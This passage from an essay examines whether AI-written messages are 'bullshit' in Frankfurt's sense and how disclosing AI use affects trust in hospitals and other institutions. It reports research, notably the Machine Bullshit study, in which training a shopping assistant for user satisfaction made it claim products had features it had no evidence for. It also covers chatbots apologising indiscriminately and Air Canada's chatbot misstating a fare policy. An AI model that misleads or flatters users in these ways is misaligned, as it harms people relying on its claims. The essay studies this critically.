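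*On Bullshit* ends with people who have lost confidence that anyone can find out how things really are, and who give up the ideal of correctness for an ideal of sincerity. They stop trying to describe the world accurately and try to describe themselves honestly. Frankfurt thought this made no sense, because people know themselves only through their dealings with other things, and human nature is less stable than most other things. Someone who doubts that she can know facts about the world has no reason to think that facts about herself are easier to know. Insofar as this is so, he wrote, "sincerity itself is bullshit" (reprinted by Harper's in *Frankfurt on Bullshit*, 2008).

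People can still speak sincerely, but Frankfurt was criticizing those who think that speaking from the heart excuses them from checking anything. A nurse who writes "I know how hard the waiting is" might be such a person. She may assume she is concerned because she is a nurse and the patient is frightened, and not notice that she has felt nothing all day. Similarly, Baier gave up her expressibility test because people often don't know why they behave well.

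If the nurse looks up the patient's file again after lunch, though nobody asked her to, she has some evidence that she cares. Concern affects what people notice and do, so it is less elusive than a passing feeling. But Frankfurt's warning still matters when comparing AI with people, because a person's signature on a message doesn't guarantee that anyone meant it.

### "ChatGPT is bullshit"

In "ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), the University of Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater objected to the common use of "hallucinations" for a chatbot's false statements. A person who is hallucinating has temporarily stopped perceiving the world as they normally do. A language model produces likely text in the same way whether its answer is right or wrong.

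Hicks and his co-authors defined bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They then distinguished two kinds:

- Hard bullshit comes from a speaker who intends to mislead the audience about his agenda, as the politician does.
- Soft bullshit comes from a speaker who has no such intention.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, because it is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it can't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they are to produce text like a person's, because its designers built it to do that.

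The three philosophers suggested that ChatGPT might meet the stricter standard for hard bullshit if its function counts as a kind of intention, because its function is to seem like an ordinary partner in conversation. They admitted that this depends on disputed views about minds. They were more confident that some of its users produce hard bullshit. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay doesn't care whether the essay is true, and wants the teacher to think that an attentive person wrote it. The hospital does something similar in version C of the hospital case, where an AI writes alone in a nurse's name, so the letter could be hard bullshit even if the machine intended nothing.

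### How the objections fare

One objection is that only a speaker can be indifferent to what it says. Fisher points out that wind in the trees may sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach may happen to form the word "hi", but neither is bullshitting. Gunkel and Coghlan raised a related objection in their 2025 reply to the Glasgow paper. As Wyatt explains in *Output first*, they noted that human bullshitters could care about the truth but don't, while it is very doubtful that a language model could care about anything.

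This is a fair criticism of the word "indifferent", but Fisher also shows how to avoid it. She proposes the term "mindless bullshitting" for answering factual questions without first assessing whether the answers are true. A system can do this whether or not it has a mind.

On Fisher's definition, whether a model bullshits depends on how its developers built it. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond, though she knew of no such incident. ChatGPT described a fall during a visit to the countryside in the summer of 1992, with laughing onlookers and a soaked but smiling Major. A month later it told her there was no record of the event, although other users could still get it to invent one. Fisher argues that a model stops bullshitting if it checks its answer before releasing it, or retrieves the answer from an outside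 source. This holds even if the source is poor, since honest people sometimes believe a bad newspaper. Chatbots that search the web before answering therefore don't count as bullshitting, and the claim that all chatbots always bullshit is out of date, even if it was true in 2024.

Gunkel and Coghlan also wanted a definition under which only some of a chatbot's output is bullshit. In one of Wyatt's examples, ChatGPT supplies a list of five recent articles on a theory of truth, none of which exist. In another, Claude reviews a philosopher's draft and finds serious flaws that he had missed. If all AI output is bullshit, so is the useful review, which seems wrong. Gunkel and Coghlan therefore recommend judging the output for faults such as falsity, exaggeration and shallowness. Wyatt turns this into a definition: an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers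 none of the inquiry's aims.

That definition suits someone who only needs to know whether to use the review, but it is less helpful to someone who must decide whether to believe the next answer. If a student guesses every answer in an oral exam and happens to be right, his answers are good, but an examiner who learns he was bluffing will not rely on him again. Wyatt also concedes that Gunkel and Coghlan's reasons are not decisive.

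In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), the political theorist Andrew Routledge held that these earlier critics had not fully answered the Glasgow philosophers on their own terms. He summarized his own answer in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (2025). Routledge says Frankfurt's project was moral. Healthy institutions depend on respect for truth, and bullshitters threaten that respect by pursuing some other aim without regard to truth. Without such an aim, there is nothing to condemn. Actors learning a script and singers performing lyrics are also indifferent to whether the words are true, but they are hardly bullshitting.

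This objection works well against the idea that the model itself is a hard bullshitter. It works less well against soft bullshit, since Frankfurt used Fania Pascal as an example even though she had no obvious ulterior motive. The actor is also a special case, because the audience knows it is watching a play, whereas a patient reading a letter about her biopsy expects it to be true. The company that sells the model also has a motive, even if the model has none.

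Routledge also argues that a model can track truth indirectly. A compass follows the Earth's magnetic field, and people use it to find geographic north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true. How well this works depends on the training data and later fine-tuning.

Routledge seems right about this, and it means that a model's output can have a real connection to the truth, but that doesn't mean the model cares about the truth. A compass becomes useless near the magnetic pole, and a traveler may not be able to tell from the needle. A guide who cared about getting the traveler home would notice the problem and mention it. Together, the objections defeat the claim that everything a chatbot writes is bullshit. But the connection between its words and the truth can be strong or weak, depending on its training and on what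 it checks, and readers can't tell which from its fluent manner.

### The Bullshit Index

If the connection varies, researchers can try to measure it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, proposed a Bullshit Index that compares what a model believes with what it claims. By "belief" they mean the probability the model gives to a statement when it answers a multiple-choice question about it. Its claim counts as 1 if it says the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. The index is:

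Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between beliefs and claims over a set of statements. It is 1 when claims follow beliefs perfectly, 0 when the two are unrelated, and −1 when claims perfectly reverse beliefs. The vertical bars remove any minus sign.

Suppose a model assigns four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. The table shows the index for five ways it might answer.

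| What it claims about the four statements | Correlation | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| True, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| False, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| True, true, true, false | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| True, true, true, true | Undefined | Undefined |

The correlation is the average belief behind the "true" claims minus the average belief behind the "false" ones, divided by the standard deviation of the beliefs and multiplied by √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of claims that are "true". The standard deviation of these four beliefs is 0.354, and √(q(1 − q)) is 0.5 when half the claims are "true".

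For true, true, false, false:
(0.85 − 0.15) ÷ 0.354 × 0.5 = 0.99, so the index is 0.01

For true, false, true, false:
(0.55 − 0.45) ÷ 0.354 × 0.5 = 0.14, so the index is 0.86

The model that claims the opposite of what it believes gets the same low score as the honest one. This fits Frankfurt's distinction, because a consistent liar's statements depend on the truth as closely as an honest person's do. So a low score does not prove honesty unless the correlation is positive.

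The index can't be calculated for a model that calls everything true, because it has no "false" claims to average. This is an awkward gap, since a salesman who says yes to every question is a clear example of a bullshitter. The word "belief" also needs some caution, since rewording the question might change the probability a model gives.

### A shopping assistant trained to please

Liang and colleagues used the index to study RLHF. They began with 1,200 shopping scenarios in which a customer wants a particular feature, such as a phone that supports 5G, and asks an AI assistant for help. The customer can see only the prices. The researchers varied whether the assistant had information that the cheapest of three products had the feature, information that it lacked the feature, or no information either way. They then compared the model Llama-3-8b before and after training that rewarded immediate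 user satisfaction.

| What the assistant knew about the product | Said it had the feature, before training | Said it had the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| It had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the assistant gave more true assurances, but its assurances were less reliable. If half the products have the feature and the assistant has that information for each product, 88% of its assurances would be true before training and 59% afterward.

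The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The model's beliefs about which products had the feature seem to have changed much less than its claims. Liang and colleagues say it became "uncommitted to reporting" the truth. Meanwhile, the share of its answers that got the highest satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%.

After training, paltering harmed shoppers' decisions more than any other kind of misleading language. Paltering means using true statements to mislead, such as praising an investment fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risk. The doctor whose cheerful manner misled his patient did much the same without words. Flowery language that added nothing had no significant effect on shoppers' choices, which suggests that empty phrases may do little practical harm when a decision depends on facts.

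These results don't show how often today's chatbots mislead people. The models the researchers trained were small, dated from 2023 and 2024, and were rewarded for pleasing the customer immediately. Companies now offer much larger models, and developers can also reward accuracy or ask for ratings after a customer has lived with the purchase. Liang and several colleagues had proposed a version of these delayed ratings in an earlier paper, using simulated hindsight. Even for the small models, the effect depended on the setting, and in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios the same training increased each kind of misleading language by only about 8% to 10%. Those counts are less certain than the figures in the table because they depend on judgments about style, and the people who checked those judgments agreed with one another only slightly more than chance.

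The researchers also told several commercial models that they had to serve both the user and an organization with its own interests, and all the kinds of misleading language studied became more common. Unverified claims increased by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. A hospital's AI assistant is often in this position, for instance when a patient asks whether to seek a second opinion elsewhere.

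*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) attributes the effect of such training to raters' preference for complete, polished answers over "I don't know", which teaches a model to appear sincere whether or not it has evidence. In one example, a chatbot without access to a clock said it was 3:47 PM in Tokyo. When the user pointed out that it couldn't know this, it agreed and apologized. DeVilling goes too far in writing that truth has no influence on the reward, because raters who know the right answer can mark down a wrong one. But the explanation is convincing for questions that raters can't check, such as whether a chatbot means what it says about its feelings.

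### From truth to care

Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshitting can apply to feelings as well as facts. A nurse who dislikes a patient and writes warmly to hide it is lying about care. If she pastes the same warm sentence into every letter, whatever she feels, she is bullshitting, even if she happens to care about some of the patients. A language model resembles the nurse who pastes the sentence, because it produces kind words when they fit the conversation, and ordinary training does nothing to make those words depend on whether the model feels any concern.

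Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, reaches a similar view through the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In Habermas's theory, people who speak to each other imply that what they say is true, that it is appropriate for them to say it, and that they mean it. Listeners can test whether a speaker means what she says by comparing her words with her actions. Monti thinks a chatbot must fail this test because it has no inner states for its words to match. Nobody knows this, and there is evidence that states resembling emotions influence what some models do. But the test is useful even if we don't know what is inside the machine, because a patient can see whether the hospital acts on its kind words.

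We can also apply the Bullshit Index to the earlier example of 200 nurses, half of whom care about their patients. We replace the model's belief with whether the nurse cares, and its claim with whether she writes a kind sentence. When 90% of the caring nurses and 30% of the others write one, the correlation is 0.61 and the index is 0.39. Once the drafting tool raises the others to 90% as well, the correlation falls to 0 and the index rises to 1, the highest possible value. A hospital's letters can become bullshit as a whole, in the sense that their kindness no longer depends on whether the nurse cares, even though many of the nurses who sign them are sincere.

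### Chatbot apologies

Apologies are a good test of this extension because an apology is supposed to express something about the person who makes it. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) describes a user who told Microsoft's Copilot that an answer it had given a few days earlier was wrong and had cost him $130. Copilot said it was really sorry, understood how frustrating this could be, and told him, "Your trust is important to me". It also asked what the topic had been, so it was apologizing for an answer it couldn't identify.

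Magnus and colleagues compare this with the recorded apology that a bank plays to customers on hold. They call that a rote apology. At the other extreme is what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, an ideal with twelve features. For example, the person apologizing accepts responsibility, feels appropriate sorrow or guilt, and commits not to do it again. Copilot's apology is longer than the bank's and fits the occasion better, but Magnus and colleagues argue that it is still rote.

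Frankfurt's definition doesn't quite apply to Copilot's apology, because an apology can be sincere or insincere but is not strictly true or false. Judging the output, as Gunkel and Coghlan do, doesn't help either. The same sentences would be a good apology from a person who had given the bad advice and regretted it, so whatever is wrong with them can't be found in the words. This seriously limits Gunkel and Coghlan's approach, however well it works for lists of articles.

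Magnus and colleagues suggest a different extension, based on work by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran. An apology reflects a view of what happened and who was at fault, and someone who apologizes without regard to whether that view is accurate is bullshitting in a broader sense. Chatbots often do this, because a user's complaint is enough to prompt an apology even if the complaint is unjustified. A person who behaved like that might only want to smooth things over.

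The paper also argues, more ambitiously, that chatbots have no beliefs or intentions and can't form the long-term relationships that moral agency requires. These claims are easier to dispute, particularly now that some chatbots remember earlier conversations. The point about indiscriminate apologies is stronger because anyone can test it by complaining to a chatbot about a correct answer.

Some philosophers defend chatbots' statements as a useful kind of make-believe. A person can use Orion's belt to find another star without believing there is a hunter in the sky, and can likewise learn something about the world by treating a chatbot's answer as testimony. Magnus and colleagues reply that this doesn't work for apologies, because pretending that Copilot is sorry teaches the user only about the pretense.

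Magnus and colleagues allow that a chatbot's apologies could become informative, though not evidence of remorse, if it apologized only when it had made a mistake, apologized more strongly for a serious one, and credibly indicated that it would avoid the same error in future. But users' preferences may not give developers a reason to make these changes. Research the paper cites suggests that people like a chatbot's apologies better when they contain explanations and empathy, and a developer can add both without making the apologies any more accurate.

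### Form letters and other courtesies

People also express concern without checking whether they feel it, and usually nobody minds. When a pension office learns of a man's death, it sends his widow a form letter that begins "We are sorry for your loss," though no one at the office is grieving. If it were always harmful to express care without regard to whether anyone feels it, this letter would be harmful, and so would much ordinary politeness.

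The letter seems harmless because the widow knows what it is. She takes the sentence as a mark of respect, and she would notice if the office left it out and went straight to the forms. Frankfurt made a similar allowance for bull sessions, in which friends try out opinions about religion or sex that they may not hold. He didn't count what they say as bullshit, because everyone understands that they don't necessarily mean it. Magnus and colleagues similarly grant that rote apologies have some value as rituals of politeness, although they may insult someone who has suffered serious harm.

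Suppose the widow gets a letter from her husband's doctor. It mentions her husband's jokes about the hospital coffee and how bravely he faced his last operation, and she keeps it. A year later she learns that software wrote it from notes in his file and that the doctor never saw it. Every detail is accurate, but she may still feel cheated, because she had thought the doctor remembered her husband.

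The two letters differ in what they led her to believe about the sender. A form letter is recognizable as one because it would suit any widow. Personal details used to suggest that someone had spent time thinking about the recipient, but language models can now add them to every letter an office sends. People tolerate form letters, but that doesn't show that they would tolerate letters personalized this way. The bank's recorded apology is honest in a way that Copilot's is not, because callers don't believe the recording is upset.

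A personal letter can still be sincere if its sender had help writing it. A doctor who struggles with words might ask an AI for help, correct what it wrote about the coffee, and send the letter because she misses her patient. The widow's belief that the doctor remembered him would then be true. Frankfurt's question is whether the words depend on what they express, and here they do, because she wouldn't have sent them if she didn't miss him.

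### What the charge means for trust

A source that is indifferent to truth can still be accurate. Passengers rely on a railway timetable, which has no concern for truth, because the trains usually run at the listed times. The same reasoning applies to the half of the hospital's letter that explains a test result. Calling the system a bullshitter warns that its confident tone may not depend on its evidence, which is a reason to judge it by its record of accuracy rather than its tone.

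The charge is a stronger objection to the warm half of the letter, which has no comparable record. That half is useful as evidence only if it shows that someone at the hospital is concerned, and it can't show this if the system would have written it whether or not anyone was. This supports the weaker form of premise 3, that AI's kind words are poor evidence of concern, and it also applies to the uncaring nurse with a drafting tool.

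A hospital can avoid the charge of bullshit by making its messages depend on facts. It could let its system write "A nurse will call you tomorrow" only when a nurse has scheduled the call. That sentence is less tender than "I know how hard the waiting is," but the patient would know by the following evening whether it was true.

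## What happens when institutions speak through AI

A message of condolence, unlike a promise to call the next day, contains nothing readers can check later, so they judge it largely by who wrote it and how. If Premise 4 is right, people who learn that AI writes such messages will stop believing them. In February 2023, students at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee learned that one such message had been written using AI.

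### A message of condolence

That month, a shooting at Michigan State University killed three students and injured five others. On February 16, the equity, diversity and inclusion office of Peabody College, Vanderbilt's school of education, emailed the college about the shooting. Two deans, Nicole Joseph and Hasina Mohyuddin, and a graduate assistant signed the email, which called for respect, understanding and a more inclusive community. A note at the bottom said they had used ChatGPT to write it.

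Perrotta's *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* reports that the office's email named the college only once and referred to several recent shootings in Michigan, though there had been only one. The Week's *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email* reports that the email also did not mention any campus service that students could contact for support.

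Joseph apologized the next day. She still believed in the email's message of inclusivity, but wrote that using ChatGPT in a time of sorrow "contradicts the values that characterize Peabody College". A day later both deans temporarily stepped back from their jobs. Camilla Benbow, who headed the college, wrote that the email had "so missed the crucial need for personal connection and empathy", according to the student newspaper, The Vanderbilt Hustler (2023). She told CBS News that the email had not gone through the college's usual layers of review. The two deans returned on April 11.

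Samuel Lu, a student at the college, told Perrotta that he found it hard to take the email seriously when the sender "didn't even take the time" to write down genuine thoughts and feelings. He took the note about ChatGPT as evidence that nobody had made an effort. Another student, Joseph Sexton, concluded that the whole administration saw students as customers more than as a community. Jackson Davis already had a low opinion of university statements, and called the email "a mask-off moment" that revealed nothing new. By April, Lu called the email a careless mistake and saw no purpose in suspending anyone further, The Vanderbilt Hustler reported.

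The case supports premise 4, but it doesn't show how much of the anger was about AI. Students might also have disliked a human-written email with the same factual error and no offer of help, though two deans probably would not have lost their duties for almost two months over it.

The deans had also been honest about using AI. Reporters at the student newspaper ran the email through an OpenAI detection tool, which rated it as likely AI-generated. But OpenAI warned that the tool correctly flagged only 26% of AI-written text. An administrator elsewhere who followed the story could have concluded that it was safest to leave out a note disclosing AI use.

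### An airline and its chatbot

In the second case, the message contained a factual claim, and the company tried to deny responsibility for it. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, while looking for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people traveling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought a ticket for $794.98 and, a few days later, a return ticket for $845.38. An employee had estimated on the phone that the bereavement fare would be about $380 each way.

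Moffatt applied for the refund on November 17. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that its answer contained a link to the correct policy.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check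 one part of the website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

Moffatt lost money by relying on inaccurate information. The law of negligent misrepresentation provides a remedy for that, but it offers the Vanderbilt students nothing comparable. Air Canada had offered Moffatt a $200 coupon as a gesture of goodwill, and apparently wanted the tribunal to deduct it from the award. Rivers refused because Moffatt hadn't accepted the coupon.

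### Experiments on messages

Experiments can give a better idea of how most people react than a few angry students can. The survey by Cavalier and colleagues, described in the first section, asked members of a patient panel at Duke University's health system to imagine sending a doctor three messages, one each about a refill, a side effect, and a possible cancer on a scan. Doctors had written some of the replies and AI had written the others. Each reply had a label crediting a human or an AI, or no label. Some of the labels were false, so the researchers could separate the effect of the words from the effect of the label.

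AI-written replies made people feel more cared for, by 0.43 points on a five-point scale. An AI label reduced satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label, and by 0.09 compared with no label. Even so, people were satisfied with AI-labeled replies 78% of the time, against 82% for replies with a human label. The label's effect was not detectably larger when the subject was cancer than when it was a refill.

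Participants also ranked five ways of disclosing AI use. The most popular, with a third of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools", which Duke has begun to adopt. This wording is accurate if the doctor rewrote a draft, but misleading if she only approved one.

Other researchers have found that mentioning a human's involvement doesn't remove the penalty. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), 2,280 people read scenarios containing identical medical advice. They rated it less reliable and less empathetic if they thought it came from an AI, or from a doctor working with one, than if they thought it came from a doctor alone. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) likewise found an "AI penalty" both for messages AI had written and for messages it had only helped to write.

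### Experiments on people who use AI

People also think less of the sender. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), a University of Arizona article, summarizes 13 experiments that the university's Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he had used AI for grading. Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less, and investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use. Gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed it, didn't prevent the drop. Trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use.

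*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a 2026 follow-up by Schilke and Reimann, tried to explain the effect. The researchers asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter from the managing director dismissing a coworker. Half also saw that he had drafted it with ChatGPT. These people gave him an average trust score of 2.38, compared with 2.81 from the others. They also considered him less authentic and less committed to his job, and his way of working less typical. A second experiment gave similar results.

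Schilke and Reimann define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions. This is looser than Baier's sense, but they also ask about commitment and authenticity, which are closer to goodwill. They propose that AI use seems unusual, which makes the sender seem less committed and authentic and so lowers trust. The data fit this sequence but don't establish it, because the researchers varied only the disclosure and measured everything else afterward.

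Doctors face a similar penalty even when they have written nothing to the patient. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 American adults each saw invented advertisements for family doctors that differed only in their references to AI. The table shows average ratings on five-point scales.

| What the advertisement mentioned | Trustworthy | Empathic | Would make an appointment |
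|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

The second row is the most surprising. People thought a doctor who used AI for paperwork was less empathic, even though this may leave the doctor more time for patients. They seem to have treated any mention of AI as a bad sign, whatever the AI did.

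In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, a newer experiment with 1,030 people, Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared doctors who use AI with doctors who never do. People rated the AI users lower on competence and on a warmth scale that included sincerity and good intentions. They were also less willing to follow the AI users' treatment plans and more likely to want a second opinion. But doctors who advertise that they never use AI may gain from saying so, and the comparison can't separate that gain from the penalty for using AI.

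Participants also knew almost nothing about these doctors beyond an advertisement. Patients who know their doctor may care much less whether the doctor uses AI. In focus groups reported in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said their opinion of their doctor wouldn't change if the doctor did. Some said they would think more highly of a doctor who kept up with new technology. People can't always predict their own reactions, but years of good care would plausibly outweigh an AI label.

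### Arguments, appeals and official letters

Asking people for money tests whether these ratings affect behavior. Niu, Wang and colleagues, in *AI helps until you say it does*, gave people fundraising letters for a charity. Letters written by people and letters written by AI increased donations by similar amounts. The increase disappeared when the letter disclosed that AI had been involved, even if AI had only edited what a person wrote.

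By contrast, an AI label didn't make messages less persuasive in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes.

The difference may arise because a reader can weigh an argument about student-athletes without caring who made it, while an appeal for a charity depends partly on whether the people asking seem sincere. This would also help explain why Duke's patients were only slightly less satisfied and Vanderbilt's students were furious. A condolence, unlike a reply about a scan, has little use apart from the concern it expresses. But the studies differ in many other ways, and none tested this explanation directly.

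Replies from politicians and officials combine information with signs of attention. In 2023 Sarah Kreps and Maurice Jakesch of Cornell published two experiments on AI-written letters from legislators. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* reports that generative AI increased constituents' trust by making replies more personal and responsive. This seems to contradict the later results, perhaps because legislators' offices have few staff to answer many messages, and a good AI reply may win trust when the alternative is a late reply or none. According to a talk abstract from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Kreps's findings also pointed to the importance of disclosure and of a human who remains accountable.

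In *Enhancing Communication Quality between Government and Citizens*, Zhang and Nie (2025) studied how AI can be used to modify messages between citizens and civil servants. They concluded that fears of AI flattening the emotion in these messages may be overstated or apply only in some contexts. For news articles, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* reports that only some kinds of AI disclosure reduced readers' trust. About two-thirds of participants preferred detailed disclosures, and most of the others wanted to be able to look up the details.

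Most of these experiments measured trust in a message or in the person who sent it. The investors who trusted firms less came closest to judging an institution. A patient may be slightly less satisfied with an AI-labeled letter but think no worse of the hospital. The experiments also recorded only first reactions, usually to an invented sender, so they can't show whether patients would trust a hospital more or less after five years of labeled letters.

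### Whether to tell people

Given these results, an institution such as a hospital may lose some trust immediately if it discloses that AI wrote a letter, but it will probably lose more if it conceals this and patients find out.

A manager who wanted only to preserve trust might try to calculate which is worse. Suppose disclosure costs the hospital one point of trust with every patient, and exposure would cost it three. Concealment then costs less on average if the chance of exposure is below one in three. Someone who sends a single message with AI's help may well expect to get away with it. But a hospital sends many letters, and a single discovery can expose the whole practice. If each letter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, the chance of exposure after 1,000 letters is:

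1 − 0.999^1,000 = 63%

The chance passes one in three after about 400 letters, so a large hospital that expects to keep such a secret is probably making a mistake, even if it cares only about its reputation.

Concealment also fails Baier's expressibility test, even if no one finds out. Patients may well assume that a person wrote an unlabeled reply. A hospital that stays silent for this reason relies on an assumption that patients would drop if they knew the hospital relied on it.

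Some of the trust that disclosure removes was never earned. If students trust a professor partly because they wrongly believe he read their essays, their trust is, in O'Neill's terms, better placed once they learn the truth. But people also seem to overcorrect. A writer who used AI only to check her spelling has put nearly as much thought into her letter as she would have without it, and a doctor who automates paperwork may be as kind as any other. A short label that covers all these cases does little to help readers tell them apart, which is a reason to say what the AI did and what a person did.

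The penalty might shrink as AI becomes ordinary, since Schilke and Reimann attribute it partly to AI use seeming unusual. An article on the University of Arizona website about their research calls the question open. But participants who often used AI themselves still trusted people less for disclosing it, and in the 2026 experiment on doctors, the penalty was larger among people under 45, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. If the penalty does disappear, the reason will matter. Patients might have learned that hospitals check their AI letters carefully, or they might have stopped expecting any letter to express concern.

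### Who answers for a machine's words

Disclosing that AI wrote the letter doesn't tell a patient who owes her anything because of it. The philosopher Guido Löhr takes up this question in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*. Speech acts are things people do by speaking, such as stating, promising or ordering. They create obligations to particular people. If a man promises to mow his neighbor's lawn and doesn't, the neighbor has a complaint that a stranger does not. When a chatbot writes "I promise", it's unclear who has the obligation.

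Many philosophers treat a chatbot as a proxy through which its owner or designer makes promises. Löhr accepts this for simple transactions. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's assistant Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. But he thinks this view fails for more sophisticated assistants that keep learning from their users. He imagines a future Alexa that promises to buy a product when it goes on sale and then doesn't. Amazon may find nothing wrong with the program and be unable to explain the lapse, and the company had warned the customer from the start that the assistant would make mistakes while it learned. In Löhr's view, no human or company then owes the customer what the assistant promised. He concludes that we must either extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that they don't really make promises.

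The tribunal was right to reject Air Canada's defense, which resembled this argument. Löhr's assistant adapts to its owner at home and makes promises about its own future conduct, whereas an airline's chatbot makes statements about the airline's fares, on its website, to people who want to deal with the airline. The same is true of a hospital's letter. If a hospital can't predict what its system will promise patients, it has a reason to check the promises before sending them, but the unpredictability doesn't excuse breaking them. Löhr's example of the chocolate supports this conclusion.

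His argument is stronger when the words express something an institution can't supply. A hospital can correct a wrong explanation, any nurse can keep a promise to call, and the tribunal could make Air Canada pay for a false statement. An official can also apologize for an institution and mean it, as Benbow may have done when she offered the Vanderbilt students her "heartfelt apologies". But if nobody at the hospital was thinking about the patient when the system wrote "I know how hard the waiting is", a manager can't make the sentence sincere later by accepting responsibility for it, and a court can't supply the missing sympathy.

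Patients' belief that someone cares also affects what happens after a mistake. In *Institutional Trust in Medicine in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Michał Klincewicz argues that patients can reasonably accept "there was nothing to be done" only if they believe the doctor cared about their recovery. People don't expect a car mechanic to care in this way. As AI takes over more of medicine, Klincewicz expects patients' trust in medicine to become more like their trust in science, which is based on reliable results. He expects them to blame the institution and its software when treatment goes badly. They may also feel betrayed by doctors who accepted the software without question.

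This is a prediction, and Klincewicz offers no measurements of whom patients blame. But it identifies a risk that satisfaction surveys would miss, because they usually ask about letters that went well. A patient who liked an AI's explanation of her scan might judge the hospital very differently if the explanation turned out to be wrong and no doctor had read it.

One of his remedies is contestability, a patient's right to challenge a medical decision and demand an adequate explanation. Applied to a letter, this would let the patient reach someone with the authority to explain the result, correct it if necessary and take responsibility for it. The right would do little for her if her challenge only produced another automatic reply.

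### The four versions of the hospital's reply

In version A, the nurse writes the letter herself and can answer for every line. But the Duke survey suggests that patients might feel less cared for than if an AI had written it. A hospital that judged letters only by patients' ratings would have a reason to replace hers, even though hers is the only version certain to come from someone who thought about the patient.

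In version B, the nurse edits and signs an AI draft. Labeling such messages lowered ratings only slightly at Duke, but in several other experiments people rated messages and senders lower even when a human had been involved. California doesn't require a label in this case, so the hospital may be tempted to leave it out. A better notice than "AI-assisted" would describe what the nurse did, for example that she had checked the result and changed the draft, if she had done both.

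Version C would probably score best in a survey, because it combines the two things Duke's patients preferred, an AI's words and a human's name. That makes it the clearest example of undeserved trust. It is also the version most likely to cause lasting anger, because a patient who found out would learn both that a machine wrote the letter and that the hospital lied about it.

Patients would probably be a little less satisfied with Version D, the labeled AI reply, but most would still be content, at least with its explanation of the result. The Air Canada decision suggests that the hospital would be responsible for that explanation. The label doesn't help with "I know how hard the waiting is," because the patient then knows that no person wrote it. The hospital could replace that sentence with the name of a nurse who has seen the result and her phone hours.

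## Whether distrust spreads to institutions in general

A patient who learns that her hospital put a nurse's name on a letter written by AI has good reason to distrust that hospital. For simulated care to damage trust in institutions generally, she would also have to distrust hospitals that deceived nobody, or perhaps courts and universities. Experiments on institutions' own AI messages mostly measure trust in the message or its sender, so they don't show whether distrust spreads this way. Two law professors at Boston University have made the boldest case that AI harms institutions as a whole, but their argument relies less on AI's kind words than on its effects on the people who work in institutions.

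### A "death sentence" for institutions

Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and a free press. They use "institution" to mean the shared norms of a whole field, such as medicine, rather than a single organization, such as a hospital. An institution in this sense lasts only if people inside and outside it believe in its purpose and competence, and that belief comes largely from their routine dealings with one another.

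Hartzog and Silbey base their argument on the idea of an affordance, a property of an object that encourages some uses and discourages others. A coffee mug, for instance, encourages people to lift it to their mouths. Hartzog and Silbey claim that AI damages institutions when people use it as its design encourages them to, even if nobody means any harm.

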